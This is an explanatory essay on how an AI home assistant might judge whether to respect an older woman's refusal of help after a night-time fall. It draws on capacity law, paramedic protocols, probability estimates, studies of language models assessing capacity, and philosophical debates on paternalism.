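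The same calculation applies to "I'm fine", which is reassuring only to the extent that people who need emergency care are less likely to say it. If 90% of people who fall and don't need emergency care say it, and 70% of those who need it do, the ratio is about 0.78. Her chance of needing emergency care would fall only from 10% to 8%.

When she says "don't call anyone," she is giving an instruction. An assistant can take that instruction seriously even if it thinks she may be mistaken when she says "I'm fine."

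The assistant may also need to find out what kinds of help the person is refusing. One older caller in Toronto turned down an ambulance but wanted "paramedics or something" to check her over, because she was "not going anywhere". Another was weak and vomiting, refused an ambulance, and asked the operator to call her daughter. A third wanted somebody other than the paramedics but had no other contact on file.

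Young and colleagues suggest that offering "paramedics" may sound less threatening than offering an "ambulance" when the risk is moderate. They base this largely on a single call, and everyone in their study had pressed a button to get help, which the woman has not done. Still, asking "Is it the hospital you don't want?" has little downside.

### What a short answer can hide

Older people often give short answers to alarm operators, even when they want help. The Toronto subscribers whose age was known were 82 on average. Older callers used about eight words in their first turn, compared with 15 for relatives and care workers who called on someone's behalf. They also gave about three one-word replies per call, nearly twice as many as the relatives and care workers did.

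Answer length was also a poor guide to urgency. Young and colleagues tried to separate high-risk from medium-risk calls using the number of words, the length of turns and the number of one-word replies. In cross-validation, their method correctly classified 63% of calls it had not been fitted to, while labelling every call high-risk would have been correct for 55%.

Automated wellness calls raise the same issue on a larger scale. Software regularly phones older people, asks how they are, and reports to local staff. *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression* describes CLOVA CareCall, a South Korean service that began by checking for fever during the COVID-19 pandemic. The service now uses a language model to hold conversations and had about 30,000 users by March 2025.

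A study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* examined transcripts from two such services in Seoul in 2024, one using a language model and the other a fixed script. Yesil (2026) summarises the results in *AI health calls fail when conversations stay rigid*. The more talkative group averaged 1.36 Korean word units per turn and the quieter group 0.50. The talkative group used words for pain, anxiety and resignation 2.7 to 3.4 times as often as the quieter group, after adjusting for the amount of text. Both groups expressed polite thanks almost equally often.

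The people in the transcripts who talked most about pain and resignation were just as polite as everyone else, which suggests that politeness is not a sign of being well. Yesil concludes that short replies mask distress, but the transcripts don't establish this, because people in less pain also have less to say about it.

People who spoke to the language model were more likely to be in the talkative group, possibly because the software let them answer at greater length. But the study was observational, so the two services may simply have had different users.

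In at least one reported case, a brief answer hid an emergency. ICT&amp;health's *When no one calls, AI does* reports that Chung Yun-hee, a 77-year-old South Korean, received a wellness call in 2024 while she was vomiting and had severe abdominal pain. She managed only a few words before ending the call. The software alerted a social worker, who arranged help, and surgeons operated on an acute hernia. This is one success reported in a trade publication, and the article gives no count of needless alerts after short calls or of emergencies the software missed.

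An assistant that talks to the same person every day could compare her answer with her usual ones. A two-word answer is more worrying from someone who normally chats for five minutes than from someone who never says more.

### Better questions than "Are you okay?"

Better questions are hard for a person in trouble to answer well out of habit. Nobody appears to have tested which questions work best in a home check-in, but some have clear advantages.

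- **"Does anything hurt, and did you hit your head?"** This is worth asking first, because someone with a painful hip or neck should not try to stand. A person who has lost her memory of the fall may wrongly say that she did not hit her head.
- **"Can you sit up, and then stand?"** A sensor can check the result, so the assistant need not rely on her word. Standing up makes a long lie unlikely, though it doesn't rule out bleeding inside the skull.
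- **"What happened?"** She has to remember the event and put it in order, which also gives the assistant a longer sample of her speech. A gap in the story may mean that she blacked out.
- **"What day is it?"** A wrong answer can point to confusion. It is weak evidence by itself, because plenty of healthy retired people lose track of the day, and around midnight two answers are reasonable.

These questions only screen for possible problems. To find out whether she can make this decision, the assistant needs to ask about the decision itself, such as what she thinks could happen if nobody comes.

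The assistant should lower its estimate after good answers as well as raise it after bad ones. Suppose the woman stands up, explains that she slipped off the edge of the bed while reaching for her glasses, and correctly says what day it is. If people who need emergency care are a fifth as likely to do all this as people who don't, the likelihood ratio is 0.2, and the chance that she needs it falls from 10% to about 2%.

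Because she takes a blood thinner, one good set of answers isn't enough to rule out a problem for the rest of the night. The assistant could tell her that it will ask again in ten minutes, and then do so. Google's watch already has a similar function called Safety Check. The wearer has to set a timer herself, and if she doesn't confirm that she is safe when it runs out, the watch shares her location with her chosen contacts.

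### Hearing, language and sleep

All these readings assume that she heard the question and that the assistant understood her reply. Someone who takes out her hearing aids at night may not hear a loudspeaker, or may mishear the question and answer a different one. Her silence is weaker evidence of unconsciousness than silence from someone with good hearing, so the assistant should try a louder prompt, a flashing light or a vibrating wristband before drawing conclusions.

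Hearing loss can also make a check-in take longer. Young and colleagues left one Toronto call out of most of their analysis because the caller had trouble hearing and communicating, and the conversation took many more turns than the others. They propose that a talking alarm should hand over to a human operator once a conversation runs longer than usual. This would help a caller like this one, provided the system does not cut her off instead.

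Open questions are unfair to a person with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. The person may know exactly what happened but be unable to say it. They may be able to answer better by pointing, pressing one of two buttons or squeezing a wristband than by speaking.

Whether the aphasia is new matters a great deal. Suppose the woman had a stroke years ago and has spoken slowly ever since. Slow, muddled speech and a possible head strike might then occur in 60% of her falls that need emergency care and 50% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio would be 1.2 instead of 3, and her chance of needing emergency care would rise from 10% to only 12%. If her speech was normal that afternoon, the same slow answer would be much more alarming.

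Young and colleagues report that speech recognition makes more mistakes with older voices than with younger ones, and that illness and strong emotion can cause hesitation, unfinished sentences and trouble finding words. In 17 of 49 calls from older people, more than a tenth of the words were fillers, repetitions or false starts. These were about as common in medium-risk calls as in high-risk ones, so an assistant should not treat hesitation alone as a sign of a serious emergency.

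Speech recognition can garble a clear answer given in an unfamiliar accent, and a system that uses only the transcript may wrongly classify the speaker as confused. Someone speaking a second language may also pause and search for words, much as someone with a head injury might. The assistant should ask the question in the language the person speaks at home and repeat back what it understood ("You don't want me to call anyone. Is that right?"). If the transcript still makes no sense, a human should listen to the recording before anyone concludes that the person is confused.

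It is night, so the woman may have dozed off on the floor and been woken by the check-in. People woken from deep sleep are often slow and muddled for several minutes, whether or not they are ill. If she was asleep, a confused first answer should raise the estimate less than it would at noon. Asking again after a few minutes helps to distinguish grogginess from illness or injury, because grogginess usually clears in that time, while confusion from a head injury or an infection often does not.

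## Judging whether the person can make this decision

A clinician who meets a refusal like the woman's has to find out whether she has decision-making capacity for this one choice. This question is narrower than whether she is confused, and separate from whether her choice is sensible. Getting the date wrong or chatting easily is not enough to show whether someone can decide about an ambulance. The tests that clinicians and courts use are mostly conversation, so an assistant can at least attempt them.

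### The four abilities

The usual clinical standard has four abilities: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. It goes back to a 1988 article by the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, almost all theorists accept these four, though some want to add an ability to value things or a requirement that the choice be authentic.

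Understanding doesn't require much medical knowledge. According to the encyclopedia, a demanding standard would exclude too many people. Many healthy adults couldn't explain how a blood thinner works. The woman only needs to understand that she may have hit her head, that her tablets make bleeding more dangerous, and that somebody could come and check on her.

It is easy to mistake understanding for appreciation. If she can explain all that but insists that she is in bed when the sensor shows her on the carpet, she understands the danger but does not appreciate that it applies to her. A stroke can have this effect.

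Reasoning means using the facts and her own values to reach a choice by steps that another person could follow, even if that person would not take them. Expressing a choice is the simplest of the four abilities, but a person can lack it while having the other three. People with locked-in syndrome, for example, may think clearly but be unable to speak or gesture. *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting* (McNeilly, Maggiore and colleagues, 2025) says the choice should also be clear and consistent. Someone who refuses an ambulance, asks for one and refuses again within a minute has not yet expressed a choice.

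### The test in English law

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* puts similar ideas into law. Under its presumption of capacity, others must assume that a person can make a decision until someone establishes that she can't. Whoever doubts her capacity must show on the balance of probabilities that she lacks it, meaning that this is more likely than not.

Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until they have taken "all practicable steps" to help her do so, and they may not treat her as unable merely because her decision is unwise. The word "merely" allows a strange decision to be a reason for asking her questions, but the decision can't replace her answers in judging whether she is able to decide.

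Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity for a decision if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. Official notes on the Act call this a "functional" test because it focuses on how the person decides. The list is close to Appelbaum and Grisso's, but it names memory separately and does not name appreciation, which fits best under using or weighing. The inability must be caused by an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which can be temporary, so concussion, delirium and drunkenness can all qualify.

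A person lying on the floor has to retain the information only long enough to decide, so forgetting it ten minutes later does not by itself undo her refusal. The information includes the foreseeable consequences of accepting help, refusing it or making no choice. If she can follow an explanation in simple words, she counts as able to understand it. Nobody may conclude that she lacks capacity merely from her age or appearance, or from a condition or behaviour that might lead to unjustified assumptions. Being 82, lying on the floor and speaking slowly are only reasons to ask her more questions.

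The government's notes on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* give two examples of practicable steps: putting the person somewhere comfortable, and bringing in an expert to help her express her views. *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice*, 2018 American guidance for family doctors, recommends looking for communication barriers and treatable causes in every assessment. An assistant could turn on a lamp, speak louder and in shorter sentences, switch to her first language, or offer to put her daughter on the line.

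The Act protects someone who takes reasonable steps to find out whether a person lacks capacity, then helps her in the reasonable, though not necessarily certain, belief that she lacks it and that the help is in her best interests. Even if she is believed to lack capacity, anyone working out her best interests has to consider what she wants now and what she wanted before, and whether a less restrictive step would work as well.

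### The sliding scale

Few people would question the woman's capacity if she said "yes, please call someone". Since the 1980s, many clinicians and philosophers have defended a sliding scale, on which a more dangerous decision requires greater ability. *Re T*, an English judgment from before the Act, states, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required". On this view, she might have the capacity to refuse a neighbour's visit but not an ambulance after a blow to the head.

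*Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviewed 41 publications that took a side on this question. Twenty-two favoured raising the standard for capacity itself as the risk rises. Supporters often argue that this balances a person's freedom against her welfare. They reason that wrongly accepting a refusal does more harm when the refusal could kill her, so the assessor should make that mistake less often. Berens and Kim found that few supporters explained how the balancing works. Most relied on the idea's intuitive appeal and on clinicians' existing practice.

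Critics say that a sliding scale lets assessors override choices they dislike. An assessor who thinks it foolish to refuse an ambulance can rate the risk as high, demand a higher level of capacity and find that the woman lacks it. The rule that capable adults may refuse treatment then protects very little, because a person whose refusal looks dangerous enough is judged incapable.

This worry has come up in practice. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, a 2022 interview study with hospital psychiatrists, describes a woman with anorexia and trouble swallowing. An assessor found that she lacked capacity to decide what to eat. After a speech therapist explained that the risk of choking was lower than the team had thought, a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. Other things may also have changed, but it is uncomfortable that the risk of choking could affect a judgment about her mind.

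The philosopher Mark Wicclair objects to the asymmetry, arguing that if the woman can weigh up the offer of an ambulance well enough to accept it, she can weigh it up well enough to refuse. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* replies with an analogy to arithmetic. A wrong answer is some evidence that a person can't do the sum, while a right one is usually enough to show that they can. The analogy works where everyone agrees on the right answer, but it helps much less with a woman who dreads hospital, since staying at home may be the right answer for her.

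Supporters of a sliding scale have a better reply to the charge of paternalism. A single standard strict enough for life-and-death refusals would also apply to small decisions, and many people would lose the right to make them. A sliding scale lets someone with mild dementia choose between two similar antibiotics without having their capacity examined.

Twelve of the 41 publications take a middle position, which Berens and Kim call epistemic. On this view, a person needs the same ability whatever the stakes, but the assessor should want stronger evidence of it when the stakes are higher. This suits an assistant better, because the assistant can respond to a dangerous refusal by asking another question, waiting ten minutes and asking again, or getting a human to listen. It does not have to hold the person to a higher standard than if they had accepted help.

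The objection still partly applies to the epistemic version. Some capable people will not produce the extra evidence, particularly those who give short answers or are tired of being asked, and an assessor who keeps demanding more will end up overriding them. The epistemic version also fits poorly with the English Act, under which the woman does not have to prove anything.

### How ambulance crews handle refusals

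McNeilly and colleagues, writing for a committee of the American College of Emergency Physicians, estimate that patients decline treatment or transport after 5% to 10% of emergency calls. Most of the danger is in what they call high-risk refusals, in which the crew suspects something life-threatening. They treat these refusals as a procedure that needs its own protocol, which many ambulance services lack. In one study they cite, 32% of refusals had no documentation of the patient's capacity or of conditions that might have impaired it, such as drinking or abnormal vital signs.

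Under their checklist, the crew first takes two full sets of vital signs, measures blood glucose, records the heart's rhythm, examines the nervous system and looks for injuries. It also notes any medication that increases the risk, such as blood thinners. The crew then explains what may be wrong, what it recommends and what could happen without treatment, and asks questions that cover the four abilities. If the patient still refuses and has capacity, the crew tells her that she can change her mind and call again at any time.

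Several conditions make people doubt a refusal too quickly, or too late.

Drinking doesn't automatically remove capacity, and no specific blood alcohol level marks its loss. A heavy drinker may reason well at a level that would leave someone else incoherent, and may become delirious when the level drops. Dementia doesn't automatically remove capacity either. McNeilly and colleagues ask crews to assess what the person can do now, and not to let a known diagnosis bias the result. If a person with dementia can't explain how she came to be on the floor, they advise recommending hospital rather than treating the visit as a simple lift back to bed. If she refuses and lacks capacity, the crew looks for a written directive and tries to reach her relatives or health care proxy before taking her to hospital against her wishes.

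Suicidal intent is different because American law has an emergency exception to the right to refuse care. Even if a person who has taken an overdose passes all four questions, the crew may still have to treat her. For an assistant, a fluent explanation of why nobody should come is not reassuring if the reason is that she wants to die.

Capacity can also come back suddenly. Glucose can revive someone with low blood sugar within minutes, and naloxone does the same after an opioid overdose. McNeilly and colleagues say that if the person then has capacity, the crew must respect a refusal even if the recovery may not last. If the person loses capacity again while the crew is there, the crew can assume consent and resume treatment. The woman's blood thinner could lead to a similar sequence, in which she might refuse sensibly at two in the morning and be drowsy at four. Unless she has left instructions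 for that situation, her earlier refusal should not decide what happens once she is drowsy.

When doubt remains, crews should consult a doctor by phone or radio. If that does not resolve it, they should do what they believe is best for the patient and record why. For intoxicated patients, the advice is to restrain and hold those "whose capacity is in question." This is hard to reconcile with a presumption of capacity, under which patients still decide for themselves when their capacity is merely in question. Legal risk probably explains part of the difference. McNeilly and colleagues report that courts tend to side with professionals who acted in good faith in what they saw as the patient's best interests, but to rule against professionals when the patient's capacity was uncertain.

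#### What paramedics do in practice

In practice, paramedics follow the checklist's order more than its detail. *A qualitative study on conveyance decision-making during emergency call outs* (Voss, Brandling and colleagues, 2020) analysed nine calls to people with dementia, drawn from 42 shifts in which a researcher rode along with English paramedics. The paramedics considered physical condition first, and if it clearly called for hospital, they considered nothing else. If it did not, most preferred to leave the person in familiar surroundings, because hospital often makes dementia worse. But one said that dementia made her more likely to take a patient in, because she couldn't be sure how much of the history was true.

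The most useful information sometimes came from a bystander. One patient looked pale to the paramedic, but a neighbour said she was no paler than normal.

Factors unrelated to the patient also affect these decisions. Simpson, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *'Popping nana back into bed'*, interviewed 33 Australian paramedics about older people who fall. Between 25% and 40% of these people do not go to hospital after the ambulance comes. Many of the paramedics saw such calls as a distraction from "real work", and this affected how thoroughly they assessed the patient. Their decisions also depended on whether they trusted the ambulance service to back them if something went wrong. Voss and colleagues also heard that fear of tribunals led to very cautious decisions. Boredom with falls won't affect an assistant, but the company that sells it may want to protect itself as strongly as paramedics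 do.

The older person's view often has little influence on the decision. Sterner, Holmberg and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 studies for *Decision‐Making for Older Patients in Acute Prehospital Situations* and found that professionals often made the decision even when it was supposed to be shared. They call for a structured assessment of capacity that also draws on people who know the patient well.

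### How often clinicians miss incapacity

Clinicians often miss incapacity, but when they judge that someone lacks capacity, they are usually right. *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* (Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson, 2011) pooled high-quality studies and found that 26% of inpatients on medical wards lacked capacity, compared with 2.8% of healthy older people. Clinicians recognised only 42% of the patients who lacked it, but their judgements of incapacity had a likelihood ratio of 7.9.

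*Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment*, a 2009 study on acute medical wards, suggests why. Of 52 patients without capacity, 38 were obvious cases, such as people who were unconscious or severely impaired. The other 14 were identified only when a psychiatrist examined them. Patients who accept treatment may also get less scrutiny. *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients* (Sandlin, Arze and colleagues, 2026) points out that emergency staff typically assess capacity formally only after something worries them, such as a refusal. The 42% may therefore be too pessimistic for people who refuse.

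Clinicians also disagree with one another about capacity. *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* (2022) reports how physicians in three countries judged the same written description of a patient. Of these physicians, 23% in Japan, 32% in the UK and 35% in the United States judged that the patient had no capacity. Most of the others thought the patient was impaired but able to decide. Anorexia is an unusually hard case, because the patient can often reason well about everything except food. Still, if doctors disagree this much about one written case, nobody should expect an assistant's judgment to match an agreed answer.

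Memory tests are a poor substitute for asking about the decision. Sessums and colleagues found that very low and very high scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a widely used 30-point test of memory and orientation, helped in judging capacity, but scores from 20 to 24 gave no useful information. *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity* (2026) cites earlier work showing that physicians commonly equate cognitive impairment with incapacity. An assistant would make the same mistake if it judged the woman's capacity only by asking her what day it was.

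### Putting the four questions to the woman

The assistant has to explain her situation and her options before it can test whether she understands them. It might say: "You're on the floor, and you take a blood thinner. If you hit your head, it could be bleeding slowly without hurting much. I can ring next door, a nurse or an ambulance, or I can wait and ask you again in ten minutes." The questions below adapt the sample questions in McNeilly and colleagues' checklist, and the answers are invented.

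| Ability | Question | An answer that passes | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | What might be wrong, and what could I do about it? | "I may have banged my head, and with my tablets it could bleed. You could get next door, or an ambulance." | "It's the boiler. The man's coming about it." |
| Appreciation | What could happen to you if nobody comes? | "I could get worse in the night and nobody would know." | "Nothing. I'm tucked up in bed." |
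| Reasoning | Why would you rather not have help? | "Last time I spent all night on a trolley. I'd sooner take my chances here." | "My husband will be cross if he comes home to strangers." |
| Expressing a choice | So what would you like me to do? | "Don't ring anyone yet. Ask me again in ten minutes." | "Don't ring. Where's the doctor? Get the doctor. No, don't." |

The first set of answers shows that she can make this decision, even though many doctors would call those answers unwise. She knows the danger, accepts that it applies to her, and has a reason that makes sense given what happened to her last time.

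The assistant should also judge the failing answers carefully. The answer about her husband shows confusion only if he has died or left, and an assistant with an out-of-date profile could mistake a true answer for a delusion. If she gets a fact wrong, such as saying that blood thinners can't cause bleeding, the assistant should correct her in simple words and ask again. She fails only if she can't take in the correction or can't use it.

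Many people would give neither set of answers. They would say "I'm fine, leave me alone" to all four questions, just as the subscribers in Toronto often gave one-word replies. The assistant would learn little about their capacity from this. Irritation at being questioned in the middle of the night is not evidence of incapacity, since most people with full capacity can react the same way. Trying once more with just the question "What could happen if nobody comes?" is probably more useful than repeating all four.

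None of this should hold up help for someone who cannot stay awake long enough to answer.

### From her answers to a probability

If the woman is acutely ill, 26% is a reasonable starting point for the chance that she lacks capacity. McNeilly and colleagues use the figure in the same way, for older adults with acute disease, although it comes from people already in hospital. Suppose that five in six people who lack capacity would fail the questions, and that one in six people who have it would fail them too. A failed set of answers then has a likelihood ratio of 5, and a passed set has a ratio of 0.2:

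- Odds before asking: 0.26 ÷ 0.74 = 0.35
- After failed answers: 0.35 × 5 = 1.76, or a probability of about 64%
- After passed answers: 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07, or a probability of about 7%

At these rates, 26 of every 100 people lack capacity, and about 22 of them fail. About 12 of the 74 who have capacity also fail. So more than a third of the 34 people who fail could have made the decision themselves.

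The ratios are illustrative but not arbitrary. Sessums and colleagues recommend a structured interview called the Aid to Capacity Evaluation, which has ratios of 8.5 and 0.21. Starting from 26%, those would give about 75% and 7%. Clinicians who use it can see the patient and read her notes, so an assistant on a smart speaker in a dark bedroom will probably do worse. With ratios of only 2 and 0.5, the probabilities would be 41% and 15%, and the questions would settle little.

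The ratio of 5 covers all four answers together. Applying it separately to each failed answer would count the same confusion more than once, and just two failed answers would push the estimate to 90%.

The starting probability matters even more than the ratios. The assistant does not know that the woman is acutely ill, and many people who end up on the floor are not. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 10% of falls like hers need emergency care. If 26% of the people who need that care lack capacity, and the other 90% of the group resemble healthy older people, about 5% of the whole group lacks capacity.

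| Starting rate | Whom it describes | After failed answers | After passed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | Healthy older people | 13% | 0.6% |
| 5% | Mixed group of older people who have fallen | 21% | 1% |
| 26% | Acutely ill older people | 64% | 7% |

The 64% therefore applies only if the assistant has a reason other than her muddled answers to think she is ill, such as a known blow to the head.

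#### Is a base rate compatible with the presumption of capacity?

The assistant can start with a 26% estimate that the woman lacks capacity, before she has said anything, without breaching the presumption of capacity. The presumption governs what others must do until somebody establishes incapacity, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that incapacity is impossible. At 26%, she is still much more likely than not to have capacity, so the decision remains hers under both the estimate and the presumption.

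They give different answers when the starting rate is high. Sandlin and colleagues mention estimates of incapacity as high as 68% among patients with learning disabilities. An assistant that acted on that figure would presume that such a person could not decide before asking her anything, and would still put the chance that she lacked capacity at 30% after she had answered every question well. The Act forbids this, because it says that nobody may establish incapacity merely from a person's condition.

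The problem also affects the woman herself, more subtly. Two people could give identical failing answers, and the calculation would give one a 13% chance of lacking capacity and the other a 64% chance, only because the second belongs to a group in which incapacity is more common. This is statistically sound, but a lawyer might ask how much of the 64% is based on her rather than on her group.

A workable compromise is to use base rates to decide how carefully the assistant checks, but not to decide whether the person is capable. A higher rate would justify asking all four questions instead of one, or asking again sooner. The assistant would treat her as unable to decide only if her own answers also showed a specific failure that persisted after it had explained things more simply. This gives up some accuracy, because the assistant would sometimes accept a refusal from someone it would have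 judged unable to decide on base rates alone, but the same tradeoff is already accepted in law.

### AI systems that assess capacity

Researchers have begun to test whether AI can make these judgments, so far mainly from written records. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots from late 2025 on anonymised summaries of 234 people whom Turkish courts had sent for assessment. For each person, the models had to choose one of four legal grounds for protection or no guardianship, and the researchers compared the models' choices with those of a board of three medical specialists.

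The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the board in 86.3% of cases, but a program that always recommended full guardianship for a mental disorder would have agreed in 65.8%. The models did worst with people who needed help because of old age, disability or serious illness, and who under Turkish law have to request guardianship themselves. They got only about 30% of these cases right, and usually chose full guardianship instead. Some of the errors are excusable because the summaries did not say whether the person had made a request, but most of the errors would have taken rights away from people who should have kept them.

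Asking the same model again would not have helped much, because the three models repeated between 94% and 97% of their answers a month later. Guardianship also covers a person's affairs in general, but the woman's refusal is about one phone call on one night.

Sandlin and colleagues built a system to flag older emergency patients who might lack capacity, using vital signs, urgency, how the patient arrived, and a language model's analysis of the main complaint. To test it, three clinicians reviewed 2,000 charts and agreed on a firm answer for only 708. In the 284 of those charts set aside for testing, the system flagged 37 of the 134 patients who lacked capacity and seven of the 150 who had it.

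Those counts give likelihood ratios of about 5.9 for a flag and 0.76 for no flag. If the initial chance of incapacity is 26%, a flag would raise it to about 68%, but the absence of one would lower it only to 21%. Sandlin and colleagues chose a strict threshold to protect patients' autonomy, and meant a flag to prompt a clinician to look again. The results probably overstate the system's accuracy, because the test left out the nearly two-thirds of charts that the clinicians had found uncertain, and the clinicians had used some of the same information as the system.

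*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (2026) tested how well ten language models rated symptoms from transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews, though it did not test whether they could judge decision-making capacity. The two best models reached an accuracy of 0.72, better than 64% of the early-career clinicians, who had watched the full recordings. Clinicians tended to see symptoms that weren't there, while the models more often answered that they could not tell, especially when a rating depended on watching the patient. It would be good for an assistant in a dark bedroom to do the same when it can't see the person well enough to judge.

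None of these studies tested a model in a live, spoken conversation with a person who was refusing help. Newer models may well be better at reading a record, but they would still need a record to read.

### What an assistant cannot check

The assistant at the woman's bedside could complete very little of McNeilly and colleagues' checklist. A watch might supply her pulse and perhaps an oxygen reading, but nobody has measured her blood pressure or glucose, checked her pupils or felt the back of her head. This weakens the capacity test as well as the medical assessment. A paramedic can tell her what is probably wrong and then see whether she understands it, while the assistant can only list things that might be wrong. If she shrugs off a warning that vague, the reason may be its vagueness rather than a failure to understand.

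The assistant also can't try a treatment and see whether her thinking clears. An emergency crew that finds low blood sugar can treat it and ask her again, and she may then accept the help she refused.

How well an assistant can judge whether she is in her usual state depends on its past contact with her. A newly installed sensor has no record of how she normally talks, but an assistant that has chatted with her every day for a year may have more to compare against than any paramedic who arrives. It could then say, as a neighbour might, whether she seems different tonight. To do this, it must have kept a record of her ordinary speech, which she may not have wanted.

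It is harder to give an assistant the legal standing to assess capacity. According to the mental health charity Mind, friends and family in England and Wales can assess capacity for everyday decisions, but a health professional such as a doctor may need to assess capacity to consent to medical treatment. Neither group includes software. The Act protects "a person" who acts on a reasonable belief, so it could probably cover an operator at a monitoring centre who listened to the woman's answers and judged that she could not decide, but not the assistant that asked the questions.

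## Choosing whether to respect the refusal

After talking to the woman on the floor, an assistant has rough estimates of how likely she is to need emergency care and how likely she is to be unable to make this decision. Before it can choose what to do, somebody, usually the designer, must also decide how bad it is to leave a confused person without help, compared with forcing help on a clear-headed person who has refused it. Philosophers were arguing about this long before care robots existed, and they disagree most about people who are able to decide and are about to come to harm.

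### Autonomy before safety

In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, Sorell and Draper (2014) propose an ethical framework for the Care-O-bot, a mobile robot that a European project was adapting as a home companion for frail older people. They list six values that the design should promote: autonomy, independence, enablement (having the means to carry out one's choices), safety, privacy and social connectedness. They argue that when these values conflict, autonomy should normally take priority, even over safety.

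Their argument starts from how people treat younger adults. A middle-aged man may depend on his daughter for meals and laundry, but she doesn't get to decide whom he spends time with. Stiff joints or a poor memory for names don't justify treating an 82-year-old differently. Only cognitive impairment does, and many older people have none.

Sorell and Draper think safety matters, but they point out that not every threat to it leads to major injury. They argue that someone who would rather be bruised for a week than stay in a chair should be free to get up. A fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90, but they still want a high bar for "major harm", because an overcautious robot could leave its user with no real choices. They also suggest that the user may decide what counts as an emergency, so if she falls and feels she can cope, nobody needs to come and help.

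Sorell and Draper do allow exceptions. The robot should refuse to drop its user off a balcony, because it could not tell whether she was competent to make such a request. It should stop what it is doing if she falls or her vital signs suddenly change. It may sometimes have to report a fall against her wishes, but they don't give a rule for when. They also assume users with "near complete cognitive functioning", and the assistant doesn't know whether the woman has that tonight.

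### Mill's bridge and soft paternalism

Soft paternalism is the view that others may interfere with a risky choice only if the person is not making it voluntarily, or only for long enough to find out whether they are. In the classic example, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*, by Szerletics, quotes Mill as saying that anyone may seize the man and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty". Mill's reason is that the man wants to cross the river and does not want to fall into it.

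The American philosopher Joel Feinberg turned this into a general principle. Under his formula, quoted in Arneson's *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is largely involuntary, or when it needs to intervene temporarily to find out whether they are acting voluntarily. The second condition fits the woman well, because the assistant can't tell whether her refusal is voluntary. It may put off accepting the refusal until it can tell. Once it is clear that she understands the danger and has weighed it, the assistant has to accept her decision.

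Feinberg counts a choice as perfectly voluntary only if the person is competent and free of coercion, manipulation, ignorance, mistakes and distortions such as strong emotion or time pressure. Hardly any choice meets that standard, and a refusal by someone lying on the floor in the middle of the night certainly won't. Feinberg therefore requires only that a choice be "voluntary enough", and the choice must be more voluntary when the harm could be grave or permanent. This adjustable standard is open to the same abuse as the sliding scale for capacity.

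Mill allows force to stop a man from crossing an unsafe bridge only when there is no time to warn him. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism, the man can't understand a warning because he speaks only Japanese. The assistant can usually talk to the woman, so by Mill's reasoning it should warn her first, especially about the blood thinner. Her case is more like the man's if she has taken out her hearing aids or can no longer follow a simple sentence.

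How long the intervention lasts also matters. The man at the bridge loses a minute, but an ambulance crew's visit may well lead to a night in hospital for her. A neighbour looking in to see whether she is making sense is much closer to what Feinberg describes.

### Should harm to a capable person count?

Sorell and Draper, like the soft paternalists, would usually accept a dangerous refusal from someone who can decide. Feinberg goes furthest, holding that the harm people do themselves by a sufficiently voluntary choice is never a good reason for the criminal law to prohibit that choice (Arneson, 2005, *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*).

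Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, objects that this excludes the harm from consideration altogether, when it should at most be outweighed. In Grill's version of the bridge example, the person crossing is calm, intelligent and well informed, but has miscalculated. We have the same information, have thought about it more carefully and firmly believe that the bridge is unsafe. Her choice is about as voluntary as a choice can be, but Grill thinks we should stop her, because otherwise she will most probably die. The equivalent on the bedroom floor would be a retired nurse who knows exactly what blood thinners do but wrongly concludes that she didn't hit her head hard enough to matter.

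In another of Grill's examples, a stunt puts the performer at some risk and a passer-by at a little risk. The risk to the passer-by alone doesn't quite justify stopping the stunt, but the two risks together do. Feinberg's principle forbids adding the performer's risk to the passer-by's, even if the performer agrees about how large her risk is.

A safety-first designer could take these arguments further and have the assistant call for help whenever the expected harm is large, no matter who refuses. The designer could argue that death permanently ends a person's autonomy, while someone who didn't want an ambulance can still complain afterward.

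Grill's examples support less than this. They depend on a rescuer who has good reason to believe the bridge will collapse, whereas the assistant estimates perhaps a 25% chance of an emergency. The woman knows her own body, and three times out of four she would be right. Grill also accepts that we should very often let people make their own mistakes. So the argument supports counting the harm to a capable person, but still allows the assistant to accept most refusals. Always calling for help would also give people a good reason to unplug the device.

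### The disability-rights objection

Soft paternalism seems mild to most people because it leaves capable adults alone. Disability-rights advocates focus on how it lets others decide for a person as soon as somebody judges that she can't decide for herself.

Szerletics sets out several objections to classing people as capable or incapable of deciding. Capacity is a matter of degree, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary. Some theorists, following the social model of disability, say that outsiders draw the line to suit a world built for the majority. The ability to decide also depends partly on the help a person gets, so someone may be found incapable only because nobody explained things properly. Advocates therefore want to replace substituted decisions, in which others choose for a person, with supported decisions, in which others help her reach and express her own choice. The committee that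 oversees the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities took this position in 2014. When nobody can find out what a person wants, the committee asks for the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not a judgment about her best interests.

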